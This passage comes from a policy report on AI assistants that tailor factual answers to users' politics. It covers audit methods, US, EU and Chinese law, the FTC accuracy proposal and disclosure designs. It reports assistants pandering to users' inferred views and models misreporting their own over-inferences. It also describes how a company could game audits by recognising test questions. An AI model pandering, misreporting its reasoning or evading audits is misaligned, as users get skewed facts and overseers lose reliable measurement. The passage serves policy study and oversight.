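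The same study tested whether invented users are a good substitute for real ones. Answers often varied more across made-up profiles than across real users, but varied less when the models were given samples of other people's chats. Persona audits can therefore show that an assistant can tailor its facts, but they are a poor guide to how much it does so in practice.

### Who can collect the answers?

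**Field audits** measure the product people use. CITP let participants read each answer before sharing it and hide any part of it. Software then removed sensitive information. This protects participants, but hiding sentences that mention their lives may remove the clearest signs of personalization.

Without a browser extension like CITP's, participants have to copy and paste each answer. The 2025 study of 800 users used only 13 questions because people in a pilot test dropped out of longer surveys. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and people who worry about privacy are unlikely to install a researcher's extension. A long audit can also change what it measures, since an assistant with memory on may store that its user asked 20 questions about the Senate.

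**Company-run tests** can cover far more conversations. For the study of names, OpenAI used 1.1 million real requests from ChatGPT subscribers, after software removed personal information. Eloundou and colleagues had models answer many of these requests again as if the user had a different name, and an AI judge compared the answers. To keep the chats private, only the AI judge read them, and human raters saw examples from public datasets instead. The judge mostly agreed with the raters about gender stereotypes, but less so about race.

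The researchers corrected for chance by subtracting the rate of response pairs that reversed a stereotype from the rate of pairs that matched it. For example, one user asked for projects for "ECE," which ChatGPT sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. If each reading comes up half the time whatever the user's name, then in 25% of pairs a woman will get education and a man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse will happen in another 25% of pairs. The difference is zero, which is correct because the name had no effect.

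A test of political personalization could work the same way. The company would have its assistant answer real questions about tariffs, first with a Republican's profile and then with a Democrat's. A judge would mark which side each answer favored. The company would then count how often answers favored the user's own side and subtract how often they favored the opposite side. The judge shouldn't know which user got which answer, because when OpenAI told its judge which group each answer was for, the judge labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype.

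The disadvantage is that outsiders have to trust the company. Eloundou and colleagues say that others can reuse their method but can't directly reproduce their results, because the chats are private. Their test also reused the user's wording with different names, so it couldn't detect differences that arise because groups of people write differently. For political questions, wording may matter more than anything in the user's profile. A regulator could reduce the need for trust by choosing the questions and the measure of divergence, and by sending an auditor to watch the test.

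**Researcher access** is a compromise between these approaches. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to the public. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Act's duties on data access and independent audits now apply to ChatGPT's search function. But a company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The research must also concern risks in the EU, so researchers couldn't use Article 40 to study an American election.

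Chat logs alone also wouldn't reveal much about divergence. People rarely ask a question twice in a row, and two people rarely ask it in the same words, so the logs contain few of the comparisons that the formula requires. Wang and colleagues add that, on other platforms, companies gave researchers data that didn't always match what users saw. Regulators would learn more by letting researchers run their own questions through the real app with realistic profiles. The 2025 study recommends that companies provide anonymized or synthetic profiles for this purpose. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require health AI companies to give researchers large-scale access to the versions that consumers use.

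**Belief surveys** measure the most important outcome, whether people know the same facts. A regulator could ask Democrats and Republicans who had consulted an assistant about the tariff which of the eight claims in the table they had come across, and pay them for correct answers to discourage partisan guessing. A survey would pick up the effects of wording, follow-up questions and the choice of assistant, which a standardized test leaves out. Surveys can show whether the shared baseline is shrinking, but they can't prove that a company broke a rule, because they don't show whether a gap came from the assistant, Fox News or a relative.

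### Gaming, privacy and cost

A company that knew the test questions could store a standard answer to each one and personalize everything else. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. A regulator can make this harder by keeping its questions secret, replacing them often and asking each in several wordings. It should also test accounts with long histories, because a company could easily recognize a new account that asks only about politics.

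A company could also cheat in a less obvious way, by making its assistant choose facts more erratically. The distance between one user's repeated answers would rise toward the distance between different users' answers, so measured divergence would fall even though the public would be worse off. This is another reason to publish both averages.

Comparing Democrats with Republicans requires knowing which users belong to each party. If the law left this to the companies, it would encourage them to work out every user's politics, which a rule against political personalization should especially avoid. A field audit can avoid this by asking participants directly, as CITP did. A company-run test could use synthetic profiles instead. Results for small groups also need care, because a table of answers given to Republicans in one small town could reveal who asked what.

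These methods are not very expensive by the AI industry's standards. At two cents per query, a million answers would cost about $20,000. A field audit with 230 users in each party, paid $12 an hour for half an hour, would cost less than $3,000 in participant payments. Human judgment is harder to scale, as the 5,760 raters in Emmenegger and colleagues' study suggest. Access to the apps is also harder to scale. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies' systems. At that rate, collecting 1,570 answers for each of two groups would take more than two and a half days. They also warn that a company's terms of service may forbid automated testing even for research, an obstacle that a law could remove.

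The cheapest reliable system would probably combine a large company-run test with a small field audit, using the same correction that Emmenegger and colleagues apply to AI judges. Suppose a company's test on a million answers finds a divergence of 0.05. A field audit then puts some of the same questions to real accounts and finds 0.08, while the company's test found 0.05 on those questions. The regulator would add the 0.03 difference to its overall estimate, raising it to 0.08, and would have good reason to ask the company why its test came out lower.

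## Would the law allow a consistency requirement?

In the United States, a law requiring AI companies to give every user the same facts would probably violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. A law that only required companies to disclose how their answers differ would be more likely to survive in court. The European Union has more legal freedom to act, and one of its laws will soon require OpenAI to study ChatGPT's effects on public debate. China already regulates how algorithms choose content for each user, but it also controls the content itself.

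### Why *Red Lion* doesn't reach software

The Supreme Court based *Red Lion* on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and no such limit applies to AI assistants. The Court has also refused to extend the scarcity argument to newer media, including cable television in 1994 and the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997).

Someone could argue that AI has a different kind of scarcity, since few companies can afford to train a leading model. The Court heard a similar argument about newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). The Herald had published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. A Florida law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply for free and just as prominently. Supporters of the law pointed out that many cities had only one newspaper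 and that starting another cost too much.

The Court struck down the law unanimously, without mentioning *Red Lion*. It reasoned that editors who had to give up space for replies might avoid controversy. It added that even if replies cost nothing, the law would interfere with editors' decisions about what to print. In joint comments on a federal AI proposal, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI. They call concentration in the industry a genuine concern, but say the government should address it by enforcing competition law.

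*Tornillo* would be a serious obstacle to a rule that let a regulator order a company to add washing machine prices to its answers about tariffs. It is less clearly an obstacle to a rule that only forbids leaving the prices out because of a user's politics. Under that rule, the company would still decide what to say about tariffs, but it would have to tell Democrats and Republicans the same thing. The Court had no reason to consider such a rule in 1974, because the Herald printed the same editorials for all its readers.

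### What *Moody* left open

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Texas said it was correcting a bias against conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges the posts in its feed, and that the government can't decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression."

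The majority in *Moody* was discussing content standards that apply to every reader, such as a ban on hate speech. In a footnote, it left undecided whether the First Amendment equally protects personalized feeds that respond solely to users' behavior and give them "the content they appear to want, without any regard to independent content standards." The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, interprets this as a distinction between editorial decisions about content and the use of people's personal information.

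The strongest legal argument for a consistency rule rests on this footnote. OpenAI makes an editorial decision when it instructs ChatGPT to answer factual questions from reliable sources. But if ChatGPT puts the 12% price rise last because a user once asked about a union contract, perhaps nobody at OpenAI chose that order. A state could argue that its rule covers only the second kind of behavior, and that the company isn't expressing a view through it.

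However, the footnote concerns feeds that follow behavior alone, while an assistant's answer reflects both the company's standards and the user's profile. The Court also left the question open. In a separate opinion that no other justice joined, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that an algorithm is expressive if it only shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked whether a company makes an expressive choice at all when it hands its moderation decisions to an AI model.

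### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

Courts have not settled this. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

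Other judges have protected political content that people made with AI. The ACLU cites *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from California, and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), from Hawaii. Both cases involved people who wanted to publish satire, so they don't show whether a company has the same protection when its chatbot answers a question about tariffs.

Search engines are a closer comparison. ICLE, a research center that favors market-oriented policy, points to federal trial courts that protected search results. One described Google's rankings as opinions about which websites matter. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), another court refused to apply New York's public accommodations law, which bans discrimination by businesses, to a Chinese search engine accused of hiding pro-democracy material. That ruling makes it harder to defend a consistency rule as a matter of equal treatment.

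The argument based on users' rights may be the strongest, because it doesn't require a court to decide whether a machine can speak. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that users express themselves through their prompts and custom instructions. If someone asks for a conservative account of a tariff, a law that prevents the assistant from giving one interferes with that person's choice more than a law that only stops the assistant from guessing the user's politics.

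Given *Moody* and the search engine cases, courts will probably protect most answers to factual questions, so legislators should draft any consistency rule on that assumption.

### How a court would test the rule

A court would then have to decide whether the rule regulates speech because of its content. If so, the government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a test few laws pass.

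A rule that covered every factual question would arguably be neutral, since it wouldn't favor any particular fact or political side. A regulator would have to read the answers to compare them, but in a 2022 case about billboards, the Supreme Court said that having to read a sign doesn't automatically make a rule content-based. The argument for consistency is strongest on elections and public policy, so a rule limited to those subjects would be more sensible policy. But it would also be easier to challenge, because it would single out speech by topic.

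The government's purpose would also be a legal problem. In *Moody*, the Court rejected Texas's aim of improving the mix of views that people saw, and a judge might decide that protecting a shared factual baseline is much the same aim.

Courts could strike down even a ban on contradictory answers. When an assistant contradicts itself, at least one of its claims is false, but the First Amendment protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and four of the justices in the majority rejected a general exception for false speech. The government can still punish fraud and defamation, but a wrong answer about washing machine prices usually isn't either.

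A ban on selective omissions would be even harder to defend, because it would be more like the law in *Tornillo*, which required newspapers to print certain content.

### Compelled disclosure

The government has more power to make companies disclose facts about their products. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the lawyer to disclose that possibility. A state can require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

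In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court applied stricter review to a California law that made pregnancy centers opposed to abortion tell clients about state-funded abortions. The notice concerned other providers' services and a controversial subject. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

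These cases suggest that the wording of a personalization disclosure would matter a great deal. A company could object to having to say "This answer favors Democrats" because that is a political judgment, whereas "This answer used your saved memories" states a fact about the product.

A published divergence score would fall somewhere in between, because it looks factual but depends on debatable decisions about which claims to count and which answers to compare. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the government might eventually be able to require results from widely accepted tests, though they consider today's AI benchmarks too flawed. They see a stronger case for making companies publish their system prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. These already exist, so companies wouldn't have to write a new statement about a disputed subject.

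### The FTC's accuracy proposal

The closest thing to a federal accuracy rule is a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed in July 2026. President Trump ordered the policy in Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the order targeted state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models."

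The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the agency has to show that a claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their decisions. The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect systems that try to give the best possible answer, so a company that secretly steers its model toward another goal could be deceiving its customers. Its example is a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices."

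The policy would not treat ordinary hallucinations, meaning false statements caused by the technology's limits, as deception. A company could also avoid liability by telling users about its other goals. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a notice in the terms of service would not be enough, and the further the system departed from what users expected, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. To support its concern, the FTC cites a figure from a Forbes column that more than 90% of users don't fact-check AI answers.

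### The conflict with Colorado

The FTC's main target among state laws is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which tries to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The FTC argues that a developer who could be liable for unequal results might alter accurate outputs to make the results more equal. The FTC would call this deception if the developer did it secretly while advertising accuracy, and it says federal law overrides a state law that requires deception.

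xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block the original version of Colorado's law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. PPC Land reports that a court order then stopped Colorado from enforcing the law while the case and a state rulemaking continued. In May, the legislature replaced the law with a revised version. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC says the new version raises many of the same concerns.

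Civil liberties groups dispute both parts of the FTC's argument. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) says that obeying a state consumer protection law isn't deceptive, and that an agency can't use a policy statement to override state laws when Congress has failed to pass a moratorium on them. The ACLU argues that rejecting a job applicant is conduct, which governments can regulate without suppressing truthful speech. ICLE would prefer uniform national rules, but it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

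A state that passed a consistency law could face the same federal objection. If the law made a company add the price of washing machines to an answer that was already true, federal officials could say the state was forcing the company to alter truthful outputs. The company would have a fairly simple defense, though, because it could tell users it was following the law.

### Objections from left and right

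Groups that usually disagree about regulation make similar First Amendment arguments against the FTC's proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare it to an agency requiring newspapers to either be accurate or print a prominent disclaimer about their ideology. They warn that a future commission could use the same power against models that question climate science or vaccine safety.

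In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), the free-market R Street Institute agrees with the FTC that conflicting state laws are a problem but opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, recall a 2004 complaint about Fox News' slogan, "Fair and Balanced." Timothy Muris, then FTC chairman, declined to act because there was no way to evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news itself. Encyclopedias used to make bolder promises than AI companies do. In 1922, for example, the Encyclopedia Americana claimed to be free of "prejudice or bias of any kind."

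Companies can also point to their own warnings. ICLE notes that OpenAI says accuracy "will never reach 100%," and that several other companies tell users in their terms to check important answers. The FTC would presumably reply that these warnings are about mistakes, and that it is concerned with deliberate steering.

A more technical objection is that there may be no unsteered answer to compare with. The law firm ZwillGen points out in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that developers have to shape a model through training before it is useful. The firm asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King Jr., but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while the other two added Henry Ford, and neither choice is clearly better.

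This objection is weaker for questions with definite answers. It is weaker still when a regulator compares the answers given to different users, because the regulator doesn't have to decide which answer is best. ZwillGen itself says a model is malfunctioning if it advises women and men differently in response to the same question. ZwillGen considers testing for such differences part of making a model accurate, whereas the FTC treats bias mitigation as a threat to accuracy.

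Some commenters were more sympathetic to the FTC's premise. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the national security think tank FDD, argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because so many Americans get information through them.

The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Policy statements don't have the force of law, so even a final version would only explain how the agency intends to use its existing powers. Companies might follow it anyway, much as *The View* booked fewer candidates while the FCC was still investigating.

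### Would the proposal cover secret personalization?

The proposal is mainly about ideology, but its reasoning is broader. Inside Privacy (2026) summarizes the theory as covering "undisclosed ideological or other objectives," which could include pleasing users, and the FTC says a company's motive is irrelevant. Someone who asks how a tariff affected prices probably doesn't expect the assistant to leave out a price rise because they once asked about a hunting license.

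The FTC would face several obstacles to winning such a case. It is targeting deliberate design choices, but sycophancy is largely a side effect of training models on people's preferences, so a company could call it a technical limitation, like hallucination. That excuse would be less convincing if the company's own tests had shown that political profiles changed which facts people received, and it had released the product anyway.

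The company could also say that it had told users about memory, but a vague notice might not meet the FTC's own standard. A user who reads that memory makes answers "more personal" may expect a recipe without peanuts, not a different account of the economy.

Proving that the difference mattered to consumers would be harder. The political shift that CITP measured in ChatGPT's answers was small, and most participants in He and colleagues' experiment chose a chatbot that leaned their way. Many users might therefore have picked the same assistant even if they had known about the difference. Deception law protects people from being misled into choices they would not otherwise make, so it is poorly suited to a harm to public debate that leaves each user satisfied.

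The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that promised consistency and didn't deliver it. Szóka and colleagues argue that the agency can't police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. A claim that "everyone gets the same facts" is easier to test, because the FTC would only have to compare answers. ICLE accepts that the agency can bring careful cases over false factual claims in marketing. The FTC could probably enforce a promise of consistency under existing law, but a company can avoid this by not making one.

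### AI that the government buys

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas." It names several ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory and unconscious bias. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt.

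Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF strongly oppose applying this list to private products, but they concede that the order may be lawful as a purchasing rule. The government can generally choose which speech it pays for and adopts as its own.

A federal agency or state could use the same power to require consistency. For example, a state election office could buy a chatbot on the condition that it gives voters in the same county the same deadlines and candidate lists, whatever it infers about their politics. This is probably the legally safest way for an American government to impose a consistency requirement. The requirement would not change the answers people get from their own ChatGPT accounts, and the government would struggle to defend a contract that tried to control those answers too.

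### What the EU requires of ChatGPT

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and requires respect for media pluralism. European courts generally ask whether a restriction on speech is proportionate to a legitimate aim, which gives governments more room than strict American review. In 2022, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Moldova's decision to revoke the license of a television channel that had repeatedly broken a rule on balanced news. That case concerned broadcasting, so it doesn't settle what a government can require of an AI assistant.

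On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, this category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

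The Act requires OpenAI to assess, at least once a year, whether ChatGPT's design or use creates serious risks to civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights and several other interests. OpenAI must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks it finds, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking these rules. Other parts of the Act cover researchers' access to data and users' control over profiling.

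Companies have to consider how their algorithms and use of data contribute to these risks. Memory involves both, so OpenAI would struggle to justify an assessment that ignored whether memory changes answers about elections. But the Act doesn't require consistent answers. OpenAI could measure a shift as small as the one CITP found, decide that the risk was minor and leave memory unchanged. The Commission would then have to show that this response was inadequate. It would also have to consider users' freedom of expression, which the Act protects.

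It is unclear whether these duties apply when ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and that the designation does not appear to separate its functions. The Act also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems," which could include the chat function. Even if they don't include it, Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment should examine how the underlying model's training and design affect the information users receive.

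A broad interpretation makes more practical sense. ChatGPT might search the web when one user in Berlin asks about a tariff, but answer another from its training alone. Memory could influence both answers, and the users might not notice which one used a search. If the duties covered only searches, OpenAI could reduce the risk in the first answer and ignore it in the second.

### China's campaign against information cocoons

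China has gone further than the EU or the United States in regulating personalization. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let users turn off personalized recommendations and delete the labels a platform has attached to them. Companies must register influential algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream" values and to give content that fits those values a prominent place, including on home screens and trending lists.

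In November 2024, the regulator and three other agencies began a three-month campaign against several uses of algorithms, including those that create "information cocoons." This term, commonly used in China for filter bubbles, comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The agencies told platforms to stop pushing large amounts of very similar content and show people more variety.

A platform could show every user ten different subjects and still give two users different facts about each one, so variety within each person's feed doesn't ensure consistency between people. The campaign shows that a government can order large platforms to change how they personalize content, but it provides little evidence about whether such orders give people more facts in common.

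China's separate rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, do more to make answers uniform. Companies must take steps to make generated content more accurate, but it must also reflect "core socialist values" and can't threaten state power. Two people in Shanghai who ask a Chinese chatbot about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square will probably both get a refusal, which is consistent but doesn't tell them what happened.

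Some of China's rules would be reasonable in a democracy, and the EU also gives users some control over profiling. The danger comes from giving one authority power over both personalization and which facts are acceptable. A democratic government could avoid this by letting its regulator compare answers across users but not choose the facts in them.

### What each system permits

No court has ruled on a consistency law for AI assistants, so the American and European entries here are predictions.

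| Possible duty | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to give users contradictory facts | Doubtful, except in government contracts or where a company has promised consistency | Possible through new legislation, if proportionate | Possible, but the state also limits which facts companies can give |
| Not to omit facts because of a user's politics | More doubtful, with *Moody*'s footnote as the best defense | Possible through new legislation; OpenAI may have to study the risk from January 2027 | Possible, within the same limits |
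| To disclose differences between users' answers | Likely to survive if the disclosure is factual and neutral | Easier to justify than a duty to change answers | Possible, since companies already have to register influential algorithms |
| To assess and audit the effects of personalization | Uncertain, especially if companies must publish political judgments | Required of ChatGPT from January 2027 where it creates serious risks | Already required in part, under state supervision |

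American regulators and researchers may learn something from the EU's audits even without a new American law. Companies must publish their risk assessments and audit reports, with confidential material removed. The first platforms covered by the Act had to comply in August 2023 and published their reports about 15 months later. On that schedule, ChatGPT's reports would appear in spring 2028, before the American presidential election that November, though they would describe risks to Europeans.

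## What could assistants be required to disclose?

A disclosure rule would require a company to reveal how it personalizes its assistant's answers, without regulating the answers themselves. Such a rule is more likely to survive a challenge in an American court than one that regulates the answers. But it helps the shared factual baseline only if someone learns from it that an answer left out a fact. Governments could require anything from a one-line notice to published test results.

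Companies already offer some of this, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's Gemini help pages, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that an answer used personal information | A "Sources" list may appear below it | Gemini tries to mention or explain what it used | Links to any past chats it refers to |
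| Record of what the assistant knows | A summary that can leave out details | A list of connected apps | A list of topics that users can edit |
| Unpersonalized answer | Ask again in an unpersonalized temporary chat | Press "Try without personalization" | Ask again in a chat with memory off |
| Off switch | In settings | For each chat, but on again in the next one | In settings, or for each chat |

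The Gemini column describes Personal Intelligence, a feature that can draw on past chats, Gmail, photos and search history. In March 2026, Google offered it only to paying adult subscribers in the United States who used Gemini in English.

### A notice on the answer

The lightest requirement would be to show a line such as "This answer used your saved memories." The company's software already adds those memories to the model's context, so it can easily record this and show the line. The user learns that the answer might have been different without the memories, but not how.

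People may notice such a line without reacting to it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

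Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. People who had read the instructions did learn something new, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

A notice about memory might work better than the AI label, because many users don't know that memory can affect an answer about tariffs. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even the more informative disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. That disclosure would also be hard to copy, because the chatbot had a hidden goal that the researchers could quote, whereas nobody at OpenAI tells ChatGPT to mention washing machine prices last when it answers Democrats.

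The people who read the instructions corrected for only about half of the chatbot's influence. They also rated it as colder and more manipulative. The experiment doesn't show whether they discounted the right claims. A warning that made people distrust everything an assistant told them wouldn't give them more facts in common.

### A list of what the assistant used

A list of the personal information given to the model would tell users more. Someone who asks about tariffs might see "hunting license (chat in March), import business (custom instructions), Ohio (IP address)" below the answer. To produce this list, the company has to record every piece of personal information its software gives the model and where it came from.

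ChatGPT's Sources list comes closest, but OpenAI warns that it "may not show every factor that shaped a response." The list also disappears when someone shares a conversation through a link, so two friends who compare answers that way can't see each other's sources. The "Don't mention this again" option could mislead people. If a user selects it for a remembered fact, ChatGPT refers to the fact less, but the original chat or file remains. It is unclear from OpenAI's help page whether the fact can still influence an answer that doesn't mention it.

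Some of an assistant's information about a person may also be guesswork. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then asked for things like a gift idea or a description of the person's home. An AI judge checked the 143,616 claims the models made about these people. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims were over-inferences, meaning they were based on a stereotype or on nothing at all. The rate was 27% in the gift task and 58% in the home task.

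An assistant can hardly describe a stranger's home without inventing details, so it probably infers too much about people less often when they ask about tariffs. But a wrong guess can stay in its memory. In a small pilot with two invented people, GPT-5.5 kept a note that one had an "urban professional lifestyle" even after that person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

Sun and colleagues recommend tagging each stored item as something the user stated, something the model inferred from evidence, or something it made up. A user who saw "Republican (guess)" in a list could then correct it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, proposes warning people earlier, with a tool that alerts them when a model could infer something sensitive from a message and suggests another way to word it.

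Anthropic limits what Claude stores. By default, Claude doesn't save information about a user's politics, religion or health. If the user allows it to, a notice appears each time Claude saves such information. But Claude still remembers people's jobs and the places in their lives, which may be enough for a model to guess how they vote.

### Finding out which detail mattered

Even a complete list wouldn't show which detail changed the answer. Users could ask the assistant which one did, and Google partly relies on this. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google says Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected apps, and that users can ask for more if it doesn't. But a model generates an explanation the same way as any other text, and it has no reliable record of how its answer would have read without the hunting license.

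Sun and colleagues also asked each model to check its own claims about the invented people. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge flagged 49%, the judge's highest rate for any model. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58% of its own claims, and the judge flagged 43%. The models that flagged the least over-inference in their own claims tended to over-infer the most, though 12 models are too few to be sure. Self-reports were more useful for finding a single model's worst answers than for comparing models.

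Researchers can compare answers to find out how a profile affects them, without relying on the assistant's own account. Suppose a profile contains a hunting license, an import business and a home in Ohio. A company generates 100 answers about tariffs with the full profile and 100 with the license removed. If 50 answers with the license and 80 without it mention that domestic makers raised their prices, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because it would almost never produce a gap this large. The license is making the assistant leave out that fact more often, even if the assistant says otherwise.

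Testing all three details would take 400 answers, or about $8 at two cents each. A company could afford this for an audit, but not for every question users ask. The company should also remove details in groups, because if a hunting license and a gun club membership suggest the same politics, removing only one may not change the assistant's answers.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) makes a similar comparison with simulated users. The researchers had another model delete only the remembered details from answers that drew on memory, and this removed most of memory's effect on the simulated user's next message. When the details stayed in, simulated users confirmed them and revealed more about themselves in later sessions. Real people may behave differently, but showing them a list of remembered facts could also lead them to reveal more. Their corrections and additions would give the assistant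 more to personalize with.

### A reference answer beside the personalized one

An assistant could also let users compare the answers themselves. A button below the personalized answer would generate the unpersonalized reference answer and show them side by side. Unlike a notice or a list, this could give people the missing fact. Someone whose personalized answer left out the price of washing machines might find it in the reference answer.

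Gemini's "Try without personalization" button already does something like this. Google has to generate the answer again each time someone presses it.

The main difficulty is that users would mistake sampling variation for personalization. If a claim appears in half of all answers regardless of profile, there is a 50% chance that it will appear in only one of the two columns. A company could generate three answers for each column and highlight only the claims that appear in all three answers for one column and none for the other. The same claim would then be highlighted by chance about 3% of the time. But this method requires six answers instead of two, and it would miss most small changes in emphasis, the main kind of change that CITP found in ChatGPT.

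Many people would never press the button. Cen, who led the study of election answers in 2024, suggested to Fortune that an assistant could start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation shape what comes next. Everyone would then see roughly the same facts first, without pressing anything.

### Why turning memory off isn't a full reset

A switch that turns personalization off would go further than a button, because it would apply to every answer. But both are useful only if the company actually removes the information. As CITP noted, account data such as a user's name often stays visible to the model when memory is off. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude's incognito mode does not use memory but can still use profile information such as personal preferences. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use an approximate location based on the user's IP address.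 Google (2026) lists the device, the IP address, and home or work addresses as sources of location information for Gemini. A model can often guess a user's politics reasonably well from their name and general area.

An assistant can also learn about a user from the conversation itself. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit in which AI-simulated users with different political views talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the assistants adjusted to it. Turning off memory doesn't remove what a user typed earlier in the same conversation. If a user turns off Gemini's personalization partway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier part.

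If all personal information were removed, an assistant couldn't give the right voter registration deadline, which depends on where the user lives. It might also guess more about the user. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* found that answers without memory relied on baseless assumptions more often than answers with memory.

DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, which gives people access to other companies' models, is closer to a sensible minimum. DuckDuckGo says it shares the date, the user's time zone and their preferred units with the model, and adds their city only if they turn that on. A rule could define the reference answer the same way, by listing the few things a model may receive.

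Most people would probably leave the switch wherever the company had set it. When American employers started enrolling new workers in retirement plans automatically, far more workers took part, although they could opt out. Most users in the 2023 experiment on X also had the default algorithmic feed, though some may have preferred it. Defaults differ between assistants. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users. Gemini's app connections are off by default, but once a user has set up Personal Intelligence, it is on in every new chat.

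### Does European law already require a switch?

Two articles of the EU's Digital Services Act concern recommender systems, which automatically suggest information to users or decide its order and prominence. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain, in their terms and conditions, the main criteria these systems use and why some count for more than others. If users can choose between versions, platforms must make the control easy to reach from where the content appears. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests or behavior.

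The EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so Article 38 could apply to it from January 2027. Article 27 is less certain to apply because it covers online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. The Act's definition of a recommender system also refers to online platforms, so OpenAI could argue that Article 38 does not apply either.

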